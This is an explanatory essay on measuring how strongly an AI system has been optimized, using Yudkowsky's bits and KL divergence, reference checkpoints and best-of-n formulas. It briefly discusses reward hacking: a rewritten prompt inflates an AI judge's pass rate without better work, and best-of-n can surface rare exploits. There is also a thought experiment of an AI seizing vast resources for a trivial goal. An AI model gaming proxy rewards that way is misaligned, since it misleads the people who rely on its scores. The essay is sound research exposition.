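# Measuring how hard an AI system has been optimized, in bits

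## What it means to measure optimization in bits

Measuring optimization in bits means measuring how improbable a result would have been if nothing had steered toward it. Each bit halves that probability, so a result that chance alone would reach one time in four measures two bits, and a one-in-a-thousand result measures about ten. The idea applies to anything that steers toward a goal, from natural selection to a chess program, but in practice it is probably most often used on language models. Researchers compare a trained model's probabilities with those of an earlier version and express the difference as one number, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

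We need a measure of optimization whenever we compare two models that were trained in different ways. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a small example, in which researchers trained two copies of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. One copy learned to imitate a set of correct answers in a single pass. The other wrote its own answers for 15 training steps while a program scored them. On the hard tasks, the starting model averaged a reward of 0.311, the imitating copy 0.785, and the other copy 0.314.

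To measure how hard each copy was optimized with a single figure, we can't directly compare the amounts of training, because fifteen steps and one pass through a dataset are in different units. The two scores share a unit, but a model that scores 0.314 could have changed very little, or a great deal in ways that don't raise its score.

### Yudkowsky's definition

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposed a unit that ignores the route altogether. He was writing about minds and mind-like processes in general, well before anyone trained language models this way, and the recipe is short. List the outcomes that could have happened and rank them by how much the process prefers them. Take the outcome that did happen and collect every outcome that ranks at least as high, including the one achieved. Find what share of the whole this collection makes up. That share is the chance that a random draw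 would have done as well. Then take minus its logarithm, base 2:

optimization power = −log₂ (reference probability of doing at least as well)

The 2023 essay *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives a small example with eight equally likely outcomes, in which the process achieves the second best. Two of the eight outcomes are at least that good, so the share is 1/4 and the optimization power is 2 bits. The best outcome would have given 3 bits and the worst 0, since every outcome is at least as good as the worst. An optimization power of 20 bits corresponds to a share of about one in a million.

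The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable and lets us add the bits from independent choices. If a process makes two independent choices and each lands in the best quarter of its options, each choice counts for 2 bits, and the joint result is a one-in-sixteen event, which is 4 bits.

The "reference distribution" is the set of probabilities that outcomes would have without the optimization, and these need not be equal. If the two best outcomes together had a reference probability of 1% (an invented figure), reaching the second best would count as 6.6 bits instead of 2. In a follow-up from October 2008, *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky describes the quantity as how surprised an observer would be by the result if they assumed there was no optimizer.

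A result can have a high count without being perfect. Yudkowsky's example in *Optimization* is a Toyota Corolla. Almost none of the ways to arrange its roughly 10²⁹ atoms would make a working car, so the Corolla is heavily optimized, even though faster and safer cars exist. Nobody can calculate the count for a Corolla. Yudkowsky conceded that exact figures are out of reach for most real problems and offered the measure as a standard to approximate. Someone also has to choose the ranking and the reference, and critics have objected to the definition on both grounds.

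### Language models and their training

Language models make one half of the problem much easier. A model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a finished answer gives the model's exact probability of writing that answer. For example, if an answer has three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its probability is 1/64, or 6 bits of improbability. So if an earlier model serves as the reference, anyone who can run it can calculate how likely a given output was beforehand.

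A model seen this way is usually called a "policy". *Definitions*, a glossary for people who train language models, uses the notation π(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives output y for prompt x.

Developers produce a policy in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate example answers to prompts. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives these two stages nearly the same formula, since both raise the log-probability of existing text and differ mainly in the text they use. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model instead writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

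That score is the reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources for it. Developers can train a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. They can replace the human judges with an AI judge. Or they can use a verifier, such as unit tests for code or a checker for mathematical answers.

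Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard recipe from around the time ChatGPT appeared as SFT on roughly 10,000 examples, then training a reward model, then RL against it. Recipes have since multiplied, so two models usually have different training histories. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 went through SFT, RL, SFT again and RL again, with the second SFT stage built from the RL model's best outputs. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied RL directly to a pretrained model with a trillion parameters, without any SFT. Some developers in 2026 train several specialist models and then distill them into one. Lambert counts nine specialists behind Kimi K3.

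A developer can also optimize a model's outputs without training. In best-of-n, the developer draws n outputs from the model and keeps the highest-scoring one. The model's weights stay the same, but the distribution of answers users see changes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) adds a third method, in which the developer keeps rewriting the model's standing instructions until the score goes up.

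In his example of what can go wrong, one such rewrite raised an AI judge's pass rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The rewritten prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects had not changed.

The judge's pass rate in that example was a proxy reward, the score that the process optimizes. The gold reward is the score that stands for what people want, and it can itself come from a model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, and trained smaller reward models on its labels to serve as proxies.

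Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it. The harder a developer optimizes a proxy reward, the less reliably it indicates the gold reward, which may even start to fall. This is why people want to know how hard the proxy was optimized.

### KL divergence

Yudkowsky's count applies to a single outcome. A policy is a whole distribution of outcomes, and KL divergence compares two distributions by averaging. For each possible output y, divide its probability under the new policy P by its probability under the reference Q, and take the logarithm. Then average these log-ratios, weighting each output by how often P produces it:

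KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log₂ [ P(y) / Q(y) ]

The answer is in bits if the logarithms are base 2, or in nats if they are natural logarithms. Gao and colleagues use nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits. For a language model, the calculation runs separately for each prompt, and Wahi defines the overall figure as the average across prompts.

Here is an illustration with two outcomes and invented numbers. The reference model answers a certain question well 25% of the time, and the trained model 90% of the time. Then

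KL(P‖Q) = 0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.25) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.75) = 1.66 − 0.29 = 1.37 bits (0.95 nats).

Swap the two models and the answer changes:

KL(Q‖P) = 0.25 · log₂(0.25/0.9) + 0.75 · log₂(0.75/0.1) = −0.46 + 2.18 = 1.72 bits (1.19 nats).

The gap can be much larger. If the trained model answers well every time, KL(P‖Q) rises to exactly 2 bits, while KL(Q‖P) becomes infinite because the reference still produces bad answers to which the trained model assigns zero probability. The 2 bits match the eight-outcome example because restricting a distribution to its best quarter, without changing the proportions inside that quarter, always gives a KL(P‖Q) of −log₂(1/4).

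Because of this asymmetry, KL divergence is not a true distance, although practitioners often call it "KL distance". It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Lambert, in *Q&A 2*, explains it as extra code length. If someone compressed the trained model's answers with a code designed for the reference model, each message in the example above would be 1.37 bits longer on average than with a code designed for the trained model. No code has a shorter average length than the one that fits its source, so the extra length cannot be negative.

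The names of the two KL directions are used inconsistently. Lambert calls KL(policy‖reference) the "reverse" KL and Wahi calls it "forward", so it is safer to write out the order.

A second mistake is to measure optimization with the divergence that training minimizes. In the 2026 lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert derives the standard result that SFT minimizes KL(data‖policy). RL with a penalty for drifting from the reference model minimizes KL(policy‖target), where the target is the reference model with every answer's probability scaled up according to its reward. Both divergences measure how far the model still is from what training aims at, so they shrink as training succeeds. The measure of optimization is KL(policy‖reference), which is how far the model has moved from the reference.

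In the classic form of RL on human preferences, developers subtract a multiple of that number from the reward, and Lambert describes much of the research as a question of how best to use a "KL budget". The penalty is becoming less common, and according to the lecture, the makers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3 dropped it altogether. Even without the penalty, anyone who has kept the earlier model can compute the divergence after training.

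### Effort, result and change

People who write about "optimization pressure" may mean any of three things, and the phrase gives no clue which.

People often use "optimization pressure" to mean effort. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) ties pressure to how aggressively a system searches against its evaluator. *SpecBench* (2026), a study of coding agents, tracks how the gap between proxy and real gains widens as the agents get more steps. Effort is easy to log, but different methods measure it in units that can't be converted into one another. Wahi lists training compute for one method, samples per prompt for another, and permitted edits for a third. Effort can also achieve nothing, and the 15 steps of RL on the Qwen model had almost no effect.

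Yudkowsky's bits measure the result of optimization. He insisted on leaving out the resources used, and proposed dividing optimization power by them afterwards to measure intelligence. In the comments on the 2008 essay, the AI researcher Shane Legg objected to this separation, pointing out that a tiny target in a huge space is trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly toward it. He was right, so bits of result are a poor guide to effort. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* admitted to having confused power with effort for years.

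KL divergence measures how much the model has changed. It does not rank outcomes, so it cannot distinguish improvement from any other change. The example of eight equally likely outcomes shows how much optimization power, which measures the result, can differ from KL divergence. The policies below are invented, and each one's optimization power is an average over the outcomes it produces.

| Policy (illustration) | Average optimization power | KL(policy‖reference) |
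|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 1.09 bits | 0 bits |
| Always the worst outcome | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Always the second best | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| Best or second best, half the time each | 2.5 bits | 2 bits |
| Always the best | 3 bits | 3 bits |

A policy that always picks the worst outcome has changed as much from the reference as one that always picks the best. The fourth policy gets a better average result than the third and departs less from the reference, because it does not avoid the top outcome. The unoptimized policy in the first row still scores about one bit of "result", since a random draw usually lands above the worst outcome, but its KL divergence is zero.

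Real policies behave the same way. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a model raise its KL divergence without affecting either reward, while a very small, well-targeted change can alter behavior substantially. They advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across different methods, which is what the person with two models wants to do.

For the two copies of Qwen, the published scores give a lower limit on the change. If we treat every answer as either right or wrong, and the average reward as the chance of being right (a simplification, for illustration), going from 0.311 to 0.785 takes at least 0.69 bits (0.48 nats) per task, and going from 0.311 to 0.314 takes at least about 0.00003 bits. Grouping outputs together cannot increase a KL divergence, so the true figures over full answers are at least this large and could be far larger. For the RL copy, the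 scores barely constrain the true figure. Finding it would require running both models and comparing the probabilities they give to whole answers.

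## Choosing the reference distribution and the ranking of outcomes

The two copies of Qwen had an obvious reference because both started from the same model. Usually there are several candidates. A company could compare a new chatbot with random text, the pretrained model, the checkpoint saved before RL, or the version its customers used last month, and the results can differ by orders of magnitude. Optimization power also requires a separate choice of how to rank outcomes, while KL divergence requires only the reference. We first consider when the two counts agree.

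### Hitting a target and nothing more

Take a reference distribution Q and a target set A, such as "everything at least as good as the second-best outcome". Suppose a process discards every outcome outside A and leaves the relative odds inside A alone. The result is Q conditioned on A, written Q(·|A). An outcome in A that used to have probability Q(y) now has Q(y)/Q(A), so its log-ratio is

log₂ [ (Q(y)/Q(A)) / Q(y) ] = −log₂ Q(A).

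This is the same for every outcome in A, and the average of a constant is that constant:

KL(Q(·|A)‖Q) = −log₂ Q(A).

The right-hand side is also the optimization power of an outcome that ranks just high enough to be in A. So hitting a target and changing nothing else takes exactly log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the target's probability under the reference distribution.

Any other way of always hitting A costs more. For a policy P that never leaves A, we can write P(y)/Q(y) as P(y)/Q(y|A) times Q(y|A)/Q(y). Taking logarithms and averaging gives

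KL(P‖Q) = −log₂ Q(A) + KL(P‖Q(·|A)).

The last term is never negative. It counts whatever the policy changed among the outcomes inside the target.

In a language model, that term can easily be the larger one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training raises a model's chance of a correct answer from 25% to 100%, which contributes 2 bits to the divergence. Suppose it also teaches the model to open each of ten paragraphs with the same stock phrase, whereas in the reference model's correct answers each paragraph opens with either that phrase or one other, independently and with equal probability. This adds one bit per paragraph, so the divergence is 12 bits, 10 of which come from a habit that has no effect on a ranking by correctness. Real training shifts length, tone, formatting and choice of synonyms all at once, and KL divergence includes all of these shifts.

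A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* described an extreme case of the same mismatch, in which an AI's only goal is that a certain coin will not come up heads on its next flip. The AI vaporizes the coin, then encloses the sun in solar collectors to power an endless search for proof that the coin is gone. The goal had about a 50% chance of being met without the AI, so the AI's optimization power is only about one bit, even though the divergence between the world with it and the world without it would be enormous.

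A pass-or-fail verifier sorts answers into only two ranks. If we treat the starting Qwen model's average reward of 0.311 as its chance of passing, no answer can score more than 1.69 bits, however elegant it is.

### Rankings and utilities

Armstrong (2012), in *How to measure optimisation power*, complained that the bits measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. An AI might find a solution that is ten thousand bits harder to reach than the human one but only slightly better, and he saw nothing to fear in that. One reply was that this depends on the problem. If half of all solutions already achieve 99% of the possible value, one bit is enough to reach that level, and the next hundred bits add almost nothing. That seems right, but it means that someone who knows only the bits doesn't know how much value is at stake.

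The natural repair is to replace the ranking with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. By a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, anyone who chooses consistently among gambles acts as if maximizing the average of some utility function, but their choices don't determine its zero point or unit. Adding 5 to every utility, or doubling them all, leaves the preferences unchanged, so a measure of optimization that changes under either operation depends partly on arbitrary choices of zero point and unit.

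Altair (2012), in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, ran into this difficulty when he looked for a measure that would account for what a process had missed. Two processes that reach equally good outcomes, with the same share of outcomes above them, get the same score in bits even if the second missed much better outcomes than the first did. He tentatively proposed dividing the rate at which expected utility rises by its absolute size. Doubling all utilities leaves this ratio unchanged, but adding a constant to them changes it. For example, a rise from 10 to 11 is a 10% gain, but it becomes a 1% gain if 90 is added to every utility. Altair suggested that utility might have a natural zero, where a process has no resources left to act with, though he acknowledged that this goes beyond the usual axioms.

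*Towards Measures of Optimisation* attempts a fix that still measures optimization in bits. It starts with the expected optimization power of an action, which is Yudkowsky's count averaged over the outcomes the action might produce. That count uses the share of reference probability on outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The paper replaces this with the share of reference expected utility that those outcomes contribute, measuring every utility from the worst outcome.

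For example, if eight equally likely outcomes have utilities 0 to 7, the utilities add up to 28 and the top two account for 13. Reaching the second-best outcome therefore scores −log₂(13/28), or 1.11 bits, whereas counting outcomes gives −log₂(2/8), or 2 bits.

The score depends on the utility of the worst outcome, so adding an imaginary ninth outcome with zero probability and a utility of −1,000 changes it. According to the essay, this trick can push the score arbitrarily low, but it actually raises the score to 2.00 bits. Measured from −1,000, the eight real outcomes have almost equal utilities, so the top two hold almost exactly a quarter of the total. The score is then nearly the same as if we had counted the outcomes and ignored their utilities. The proposal still fails, because an outcome that can never happen shouldn't affect the score.

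Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, connected utility to bits differently. For any utility function u over finitely many outcomes, one can build a probability model M in which better outcomes are more likely by setting log₂ M(x) = a·u(x) + b, where a is any positive number and b makes the probabilities add up to 1. A code designed for M gives shorter descriptions to outcomes that are more likely under M, so raising expected utility is the same as shortening the average description of the world.

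This equivalence can't serve as a measure of optimization, because a is a free parameter. With utilities 0 to 7 and a = 1, moving from utility 3 to utility 6 saves 3 bits. If we double every utility, the same move saves 6 bits. As *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out, the "bits" here are just units of utility under another name. In RL with a KL penalty, the scale does mean something, because the size of the penalty determines how strongly the target distribution favors high-reward answers, but the developer chooses that scale.

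### Close to an impossibility result

The writers of that essay then asked whether any measure based on utility could behave well. They wanted six things of a score that compares a policy with a reference:

- Small changes in the inputs cause only small changes in the score.
- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number changes nothing.
- Adding a constant to every utility changes nothing.
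- The score is zero if the policy's expected utility equals the reference's.
- Higher expected utility always earns a higher score.
- A random mixture of two policies scores the matching average of their scores.

The only measures with all six properties are versions of expected utility, shifted so that the reference distribution scores zero and with a unit fixed by some rule. The last property requires a policy's score to be an average of scores for single outcomes. The fifth requires those averages to rank every gamble exactly as expected utility does, and by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, this is possible only if the outcome scores are shifted and rescaled copies of the original utilities. The fourth property then fixes the shift.

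So the six requirements are consistent, but together they leave nothing new to measure. This result narrows the search without quite ending it, because someone could still find an illuminating rule for the unit.

Yudkowsky's count avoids this problem because it fails three of the six conditions: continuity, the zero condition, and the rule that higher expected utility scores higher. The last failure appears when three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4. A policy that always gets the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores log₂(3/2) = 0.58 bits. A policy that gets the best outcome half the time and the worst the other half has a lower expected utility, 2, but a higher score, 0.79 bits.

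Whether this is a flaw in measuring optimization in bits depends on what the bits are for. Robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it may be harder than getting a menial job that pays more, and a measure of difficulty should be able to score the robbery higher. For language models, this is a good reason to report the reward alongside the bits rather than try to combine them.

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, proposed giving up the averaging property. He starts with a measure of disturbance that ignores goals, such as KL divergence, and credits a policy with the least disturbance that could have produced an expected utility at least as high as the policy's. Any further disturbance earns no credit. The minimum of 0.69 bits for the Qwen copy that learned by imitation is one such figure.

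The order of the two distributions in the divergence also matters. Garrabrant's formula puts the reference first, so a policy that is certain to get the single best outcome scores infinity. If the policy comes first, its score is 3 bits in the eight-outcome case, which is more useful for comparing models.

Others prefer to drop utilities and keep only the ranking. *Order-theoretic optimization* treats optimization as movement up an ordering of states. An ordering is enough to tell whether a process is moving up, but comparing how strongly two processes do so takes more structure, such as a probability measure. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) describes another problem, for processes that run over time. A ranking alone isn't enough to add up the quality of the states along the way. It can identify the best, worst or median state, but someone still has to choose which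 of these to use.

### Objections to the reference

The reference distribution is supposed to describe the world without the optimizer, but Altair could not work out what "without the optimizer" means in general. It could mean that the machine is absent, that it is present but idle, or that it never existed. He could imagine an answer for an AI in a box, but found it much harder for evolution or a forest fire.

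A commenter suggested using noise in place of the optimizer's output as the baseline. For an AI that acts only through a gigabit connection, every possible signal would be equally likely. This baseline separates skill from physical power, so a paralyzed person doesn't count as less intelligent. Altair objected that noise is not a neutral baseline, because a car with random controls lurches about and hits things, while a car with no ability at all stays parked.

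The two baselines also give very different numbers. The AI's divergence from noise can reach a billion bits per second, while its divergence from a reference that is certain to stay silent is infinite if it sends anything. A usable reference has to spread its probability over the things that might plausibly have happened.

Knowing how a system works doesn't change its optimization score if the reference distribution describes what would happen without the system. If the distribution instead described what the observer expects the system to do, the result wouldn't surprise a programmer who knew where their program would end up, and the optimization would seem to vanish. The discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of someone who builds a robot to tidy a room and believes the room would have had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without it. If the robot tidies the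 room, it scores 11 bits, even if the builder knew it would succeed. Instead of imagining the room without the robot, an experimenter can set up the same mess twice and put the robot in only once.

Yudkowsky similarly counted a program that plays provably perfect checkers as an optimizer, even though one might say that it merely follows its rules, as water runs downhill. He considered it the most powerful optimizer possible for that game, though maybe not the most efficient.

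The controlled experiment is easy to run on language models because a developer can give the earlier checkpoint the same prompts. The number of bits then no longer depends on anyone's state of mind, though it still depends on which checkpoint the developer picks.

Another objection is that an easy action can score many bits. Suppose one button brings about the best possible world, another produces a taco, and both are equally easy to press. If the reference distribution treats all states of the world as equally likely, pressing the first button scores a huge number of bits. The remedy is to define the reference distribution over button presses instead. A random press brings about the best world half the time, so pressing the first button scores one bit.

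This works in general for KL divergence because, if the rest of the world responds to the agent's outputs by the same rules in both cases, the divergence further downstream can't exceed the divergence of the outputs. The critic who came up with the buttons anticipated this response and replied, mostly correctly, that the whole problem is then to find the right default distribution.

Critics also objected that the measure ignores the resources a system uses. A commenter on *Optimization* argued that if resources don't count, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search. Armstrong replied that time counts indirectly. If someone will smash an AI in a year and it spends that year searching, it achieves nothing and scores zero. On this view, the score applies to the code together with its hardware and power supply, not to the algorithm alone.

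Yudkowsky had proposed dividing the bits by the resources, but in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, from October 2008, he called this "a very naive method". One mind might get 40 bits out of a trillion operations and another 80 bits out of two trillion. The ratios are equal, yet he thought the second mind was probably better designed. He was willing to accept a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources.

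The score also grows with the number of runs, which is a smaller problem. In one commenter's example, a robot that always solves an eight-state puzzle scores 3 bits for solving it once and 6 for solving it twice, though it is no stronger. Averaging the score over runs easily fixes this. For a language model, the average needs a stated unit, because bits per answer, per conversation and per month of traffic are very different quantities.

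A high score is weaker evidence of an optimizer than it looks. If every optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence *against* an optimizer, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. The score is even weaker evidence if we choose the ranking after the fact. For example, if we rank "the laws of physics hold" above everything else, any object seems to be succeeding perfectly. With a sensible reference distribution, the score in that example is zero, because the laws would have held anyway.

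When a system's goal is unknown, *Optimization* suggests accepting a guess about the goal only if it helps predict the system's behavior. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) develops a measure along these lines, based on how accurately a utility function predicts a system's decisions.

### Which earlier model?

For an AI system the practical candidates are few, and each answers a different question.

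| Reference | Question it answers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| All strings equally likely | How far is the model from random text? | Almost all the bits go to producing language at all |
| Pretrained base model | How much has all later training changed? | Learning the chat format counts too |
| SFT checkpoint | How much has RL changed? | Anything SFT did is invisible |
| Previous release | How different is this from what users had? | The previous release was already optimized |

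The uniform reference is closest to Yudkowsky's original picture but the least useful here. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each 100-token string has an improbability of 1,661 bits. A model's divergence from this reference is 1,661 bits minus the entropy of its answers (their average improbability under the model itself). The divergence therefore measures how predictable the model is, and a broken model that prints the same gibberish every time gets the maximum.

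A puzzle from the 2008 discussions has the same source. One task is to output ten million identical bits. Only two strings qualify (all zeros and all ones), so success scores 9,999,999 bits. The other task is to output ten million bits that play as a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, even though any programmer would find this task much harder. Yudkowsky answered that the first task really is harder for a mind guessing blindly, and that what people find impressive is a more complicated notion built on top of the bits. Using a pretrained model as the reference mostly removes the puzzle, because the model was trained on plenty of repetition and gives a long run of zeros a far higher probability than blind guessing does.

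The pretrained model is the natural reference for measuring a developer's total influence over behavior after pretraining. Some of that influence is trivial. A base model's training data may contain little text formatted as a chat, so a finished assistant can score many bits of optimization just for ending its turn in the right place.

To isolate the effect of RL, the reference has to be a checkpoint from before the first RL stage. In recent training recipes, a later checkpoint may already contain the effects of earlier RL, which can make a heavily optimized model look lightly optimized. DeepSeek-R1's second round of SFT, for example, imitated the output of its first round of RL. If the reference is the checkpoint after that SFT, it already includes what the first round of RL achieved, so the measurement leaves that out. Models that imitate a set of RL-trained specialists raise the same problem.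 Ring-Zero had no SFT, so its reference is the base model.

The previous release is a good reference distribution for measuring what changed for users. It gives little information about the total optimization, because ten small updates can together change a model a lot, and the divergences of successive steps can't simply be added to get the overall divergence.

The effect of swapping references has an exact formula. For a policy P and two references Q₁ and Q₂,

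KL(P‖Q₁) − KL(P‖Q₂) = Σ P(y) · log₂ [ Q₂(y) / Q₁(y) ].

The shift depends on which outputs P favors, so it differs from one policy to the next and can reverse a comparison between them.

The eight-outcome example shows this. The first reference represents a base model and is uniform, with a probability of 1/8 for each outcome. The second represents an SFT checkpoint that already gives good outcomes more probability. From best to worst, its probabilities are 1/4, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8, and 1/16 for each of the last four. All the numbers are invented.

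| Policy (illustration) | Average optimization power, uniform | Average optimization power, SFT | KL, uniform | KL, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the uniform reference | 1.09 bits | 0.58 bits | 0 bits | 0.25 bits |
| Always the second best | 2 bits | 1 bit | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| Best or second best, half the time each | 2.5 bits | 1.5 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| One of the four worst, equally often | 0.32 bits | 0.15 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |

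Reaching the second-best outcome counts as 2 bits against the uniform reference but only 1 bit against the SFT checkpoint, which already does at least that well half the time. The choice of reference also determines which policy changed more, as the KL columns of the last two rows show. The policy that targets the top two outcomes moved twice as far as the one that ends up among the bottom four when measured from the uniform reference, but half as far when measured from the SFT checkpoint. A developer who picks the reference after seeing the results could report either ratio, so a fair comparison requires naming the reference beforehand.

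## Calculating the bits when the best of several samples is kept

Best-of-n sampling fixes both the reference, which is the model that draws the samples, and the ranking, which is the score that picks the winner. It is also a common way to optimize a language model, and we can calculate its divergence by hand, which makes it a good yardstick. For example, a divergence of 8.5 bits is about what keeping the best of 1,000 answers produces.

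### Deriving the formula

If scores vary continuously and no two answers tie, each answer's score can be replaced by its percentile u, the share of the reference model's answers that score lower. The percentile of a single answer drawn from the reference model is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Best-of-n changes only how often each percentile is selected, so the divergence can be calculated from the percentiles alone.

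The winner falls below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the winner's probability density, n·uⁿ⁻¹. The reference density is 1 everywhere, so the log-ratio at percentile u is

ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) = ln n + (n − 1)·ln u.

KL divergence is the average of this log-ratio over the winners. Integration by parts shows that ln u averages −1/n, and therefore

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, or log₂ n − 1.44·(n − 1)/n bits.

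| n | log₂ n | KL(best-of-n‖reference) | Average optimization power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.9 bits (0.64 nats) | 3.0 bits |
| 16 | 4.0 | 2.6 bits (1.84 nats) | 4.9 bits |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 8.5 bits (5.9 nats) | 10.8 bits |
| 60,000 | 15.9 | 14.4 bits (10.0 nats) | 16.7 bits |

The divergence of best-of-n falls short of log₂ n bits by (n − 1)/n nats, which never exceeds 1 nat, or 1.44 bits. A policy that always landed in the top 1/n and changed nothing else would have a divergence of exactly log₂ n bits, but best-of-n is less reliable. With n = 16, all sixteen draws miss the top sixteenth about 36% of the time. The log-ratio reaches log₂ n only at the very top percentile, so log₂ n is the max-divergence and the average is lower.

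The last column gives the average of Yudkowsky's count over the winners, which is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n nats. It is higher than the KL divergence partly because even an unoptimized draw averages 1.44 bits on this count.

Each doubling of n adds roughly one bit, so large divergences take many samples, with 20 bits requiring nearly 3 million per answer. A developer can reach the same divergence with fewer samples by selecting piece by piece, because the divergences of successive choices add up. Keeping the best of four candidates at each of ten paragraphs takes 40 paragraph samples and can reach 9.2 bits. Using the same 40 paragraphs to write four complete answers and keeping the best one gives at most 0.9 bits.

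### Where the formula overstates

Researchers, including Gao and colleagues, used this formula for years as if it were exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that it is only an upper bound for real language models.

A language model's answers are discrete, so each one takes up an interval of percentiles as wide as its probability. Best-of-n returns an answer when the highest of the n sampled percentiles falls inside that answer's interval. If F is the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than an answer y, and F₋ is the share that score strictly lower, best-of-n returns y with probability Fⁿ − F₋ⁿ.

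*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a simple proof of the result. The formula is exact for the continuous percentiles. Turning percentiles into answers groups many of them together, and grouping can't increase a KL divergence, so the formula is an upper bound for the answers. This argument also covers ties, as long as selection doesn't change the relative odds of tied answers.

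Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad one only if every draw is bad, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. However large n gets, the good answer's probability can at most double, so the divergence can never exceed 1 bit.

| n | Formula | True divergence | Their estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 bits | 0.19 bits | 0.26 bits |
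| 4 | 0.92 bits | 0.66 bits | 0.72 bits |
| 16 | 2.65 bits | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 1,000 | 8.52 bits | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits |

The formula's error depends on how likely the n draws are to repeat an answer. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. This is negligible for essays. Even if the most likely essay had a probability of one in a billion, the error at n = 1,000 would be at most 0.002 nats. But for prompts with short factual answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found that the formula had become loose by n = 20 in a test with Google's Gemma 9B.

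The true divergence can also stall and then climb again. In another of their examples, the best of five answers has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four share the rest equally. At n = 1,000 the formula gives 8.5 bits, but the true divergence is 2.6 because the draws have only a 10% chance of including the best answer. It climbs to 13.3 bits once n is large enough that the draws almost always include that answer. This matters for safety if the top-scoring answer is an exploit. As Wahi points out, best-of-n can return only what the base model could already produce, so finding a rare exploit depends on its base probability and the number of draws.

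Their estimator uses something a developer can observe, the probability ε that the reference model gives to the answer that won:

estimate = (1 − ε)ⁿ · [ln n + (n − 1)·ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ) · ln[(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)/ε] nats.

The quantity 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ is the chance that an answer with probability ε turns up at least once in n draws. When that chance is small, the estimate is close to the original formula. When it is near 1, the estimate is close to ln(1/ε), the divergence of a policy that always gives this answer. A developer would average the estimate over many runs. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that this average never falls below the true divergence. Their numerical tests support this, but they have not proved it.

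The estimator assumes that every answer has a different score, which is far from true with a pass-or-fail verifier. Thousands of correct proofs can tie, each with a tiny ε, and the estimator then returns almost the full value of the formula, even though the true divergence cannot exceed −log₂ of the pass rate. For the starting Qwen model, treating 0.311 as its pass rate on every task, best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.66 bits, about one bit below the formula. Calculating the divergence directly from the pass rate is better with such a verifier.

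### The most reward for a given divergence

A yardstick is more useful if we know how efficient it is. Among all policies within a given KL divergence of the reference Q, the one with the highest average reward r is an exponentially tilted distribution:

P_β(y) = Q(y)·e^(β·r(y)) / Z.

Here β sets the strength of the tilt, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) proves this by convexity, but there is a shorter route. For any policy P, averaging the logarithm of P/P_β over P and rearranging gives

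β·(average reward of P) − KL(P‖Q) = ln Z − KL(P‖P_β).

Only the last term on the right depends on P, and it is zero when P is the tilted distribution and positive otherwise. The left side is therefore largest for the tilted distribution, so any other policy with the same divergence from Q has a lower average reward.

Best-of-n can fall well short of this optimum. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three answers, which have probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The average reward of a single draw is 0.086. Best-of-4 raises this to 0.239 with a divergence of 0.61 bits (0.42 nats), but a tilted distribution with the same divergence reaches 0.318. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers, so it raises the probability of the middle answer from 20% to 50%. Tilting also uses the size of the rewards, so it puts the extra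 probability on the top answer. In the paper's plot, best-of-n does not come close to the optimum until n is about 50.

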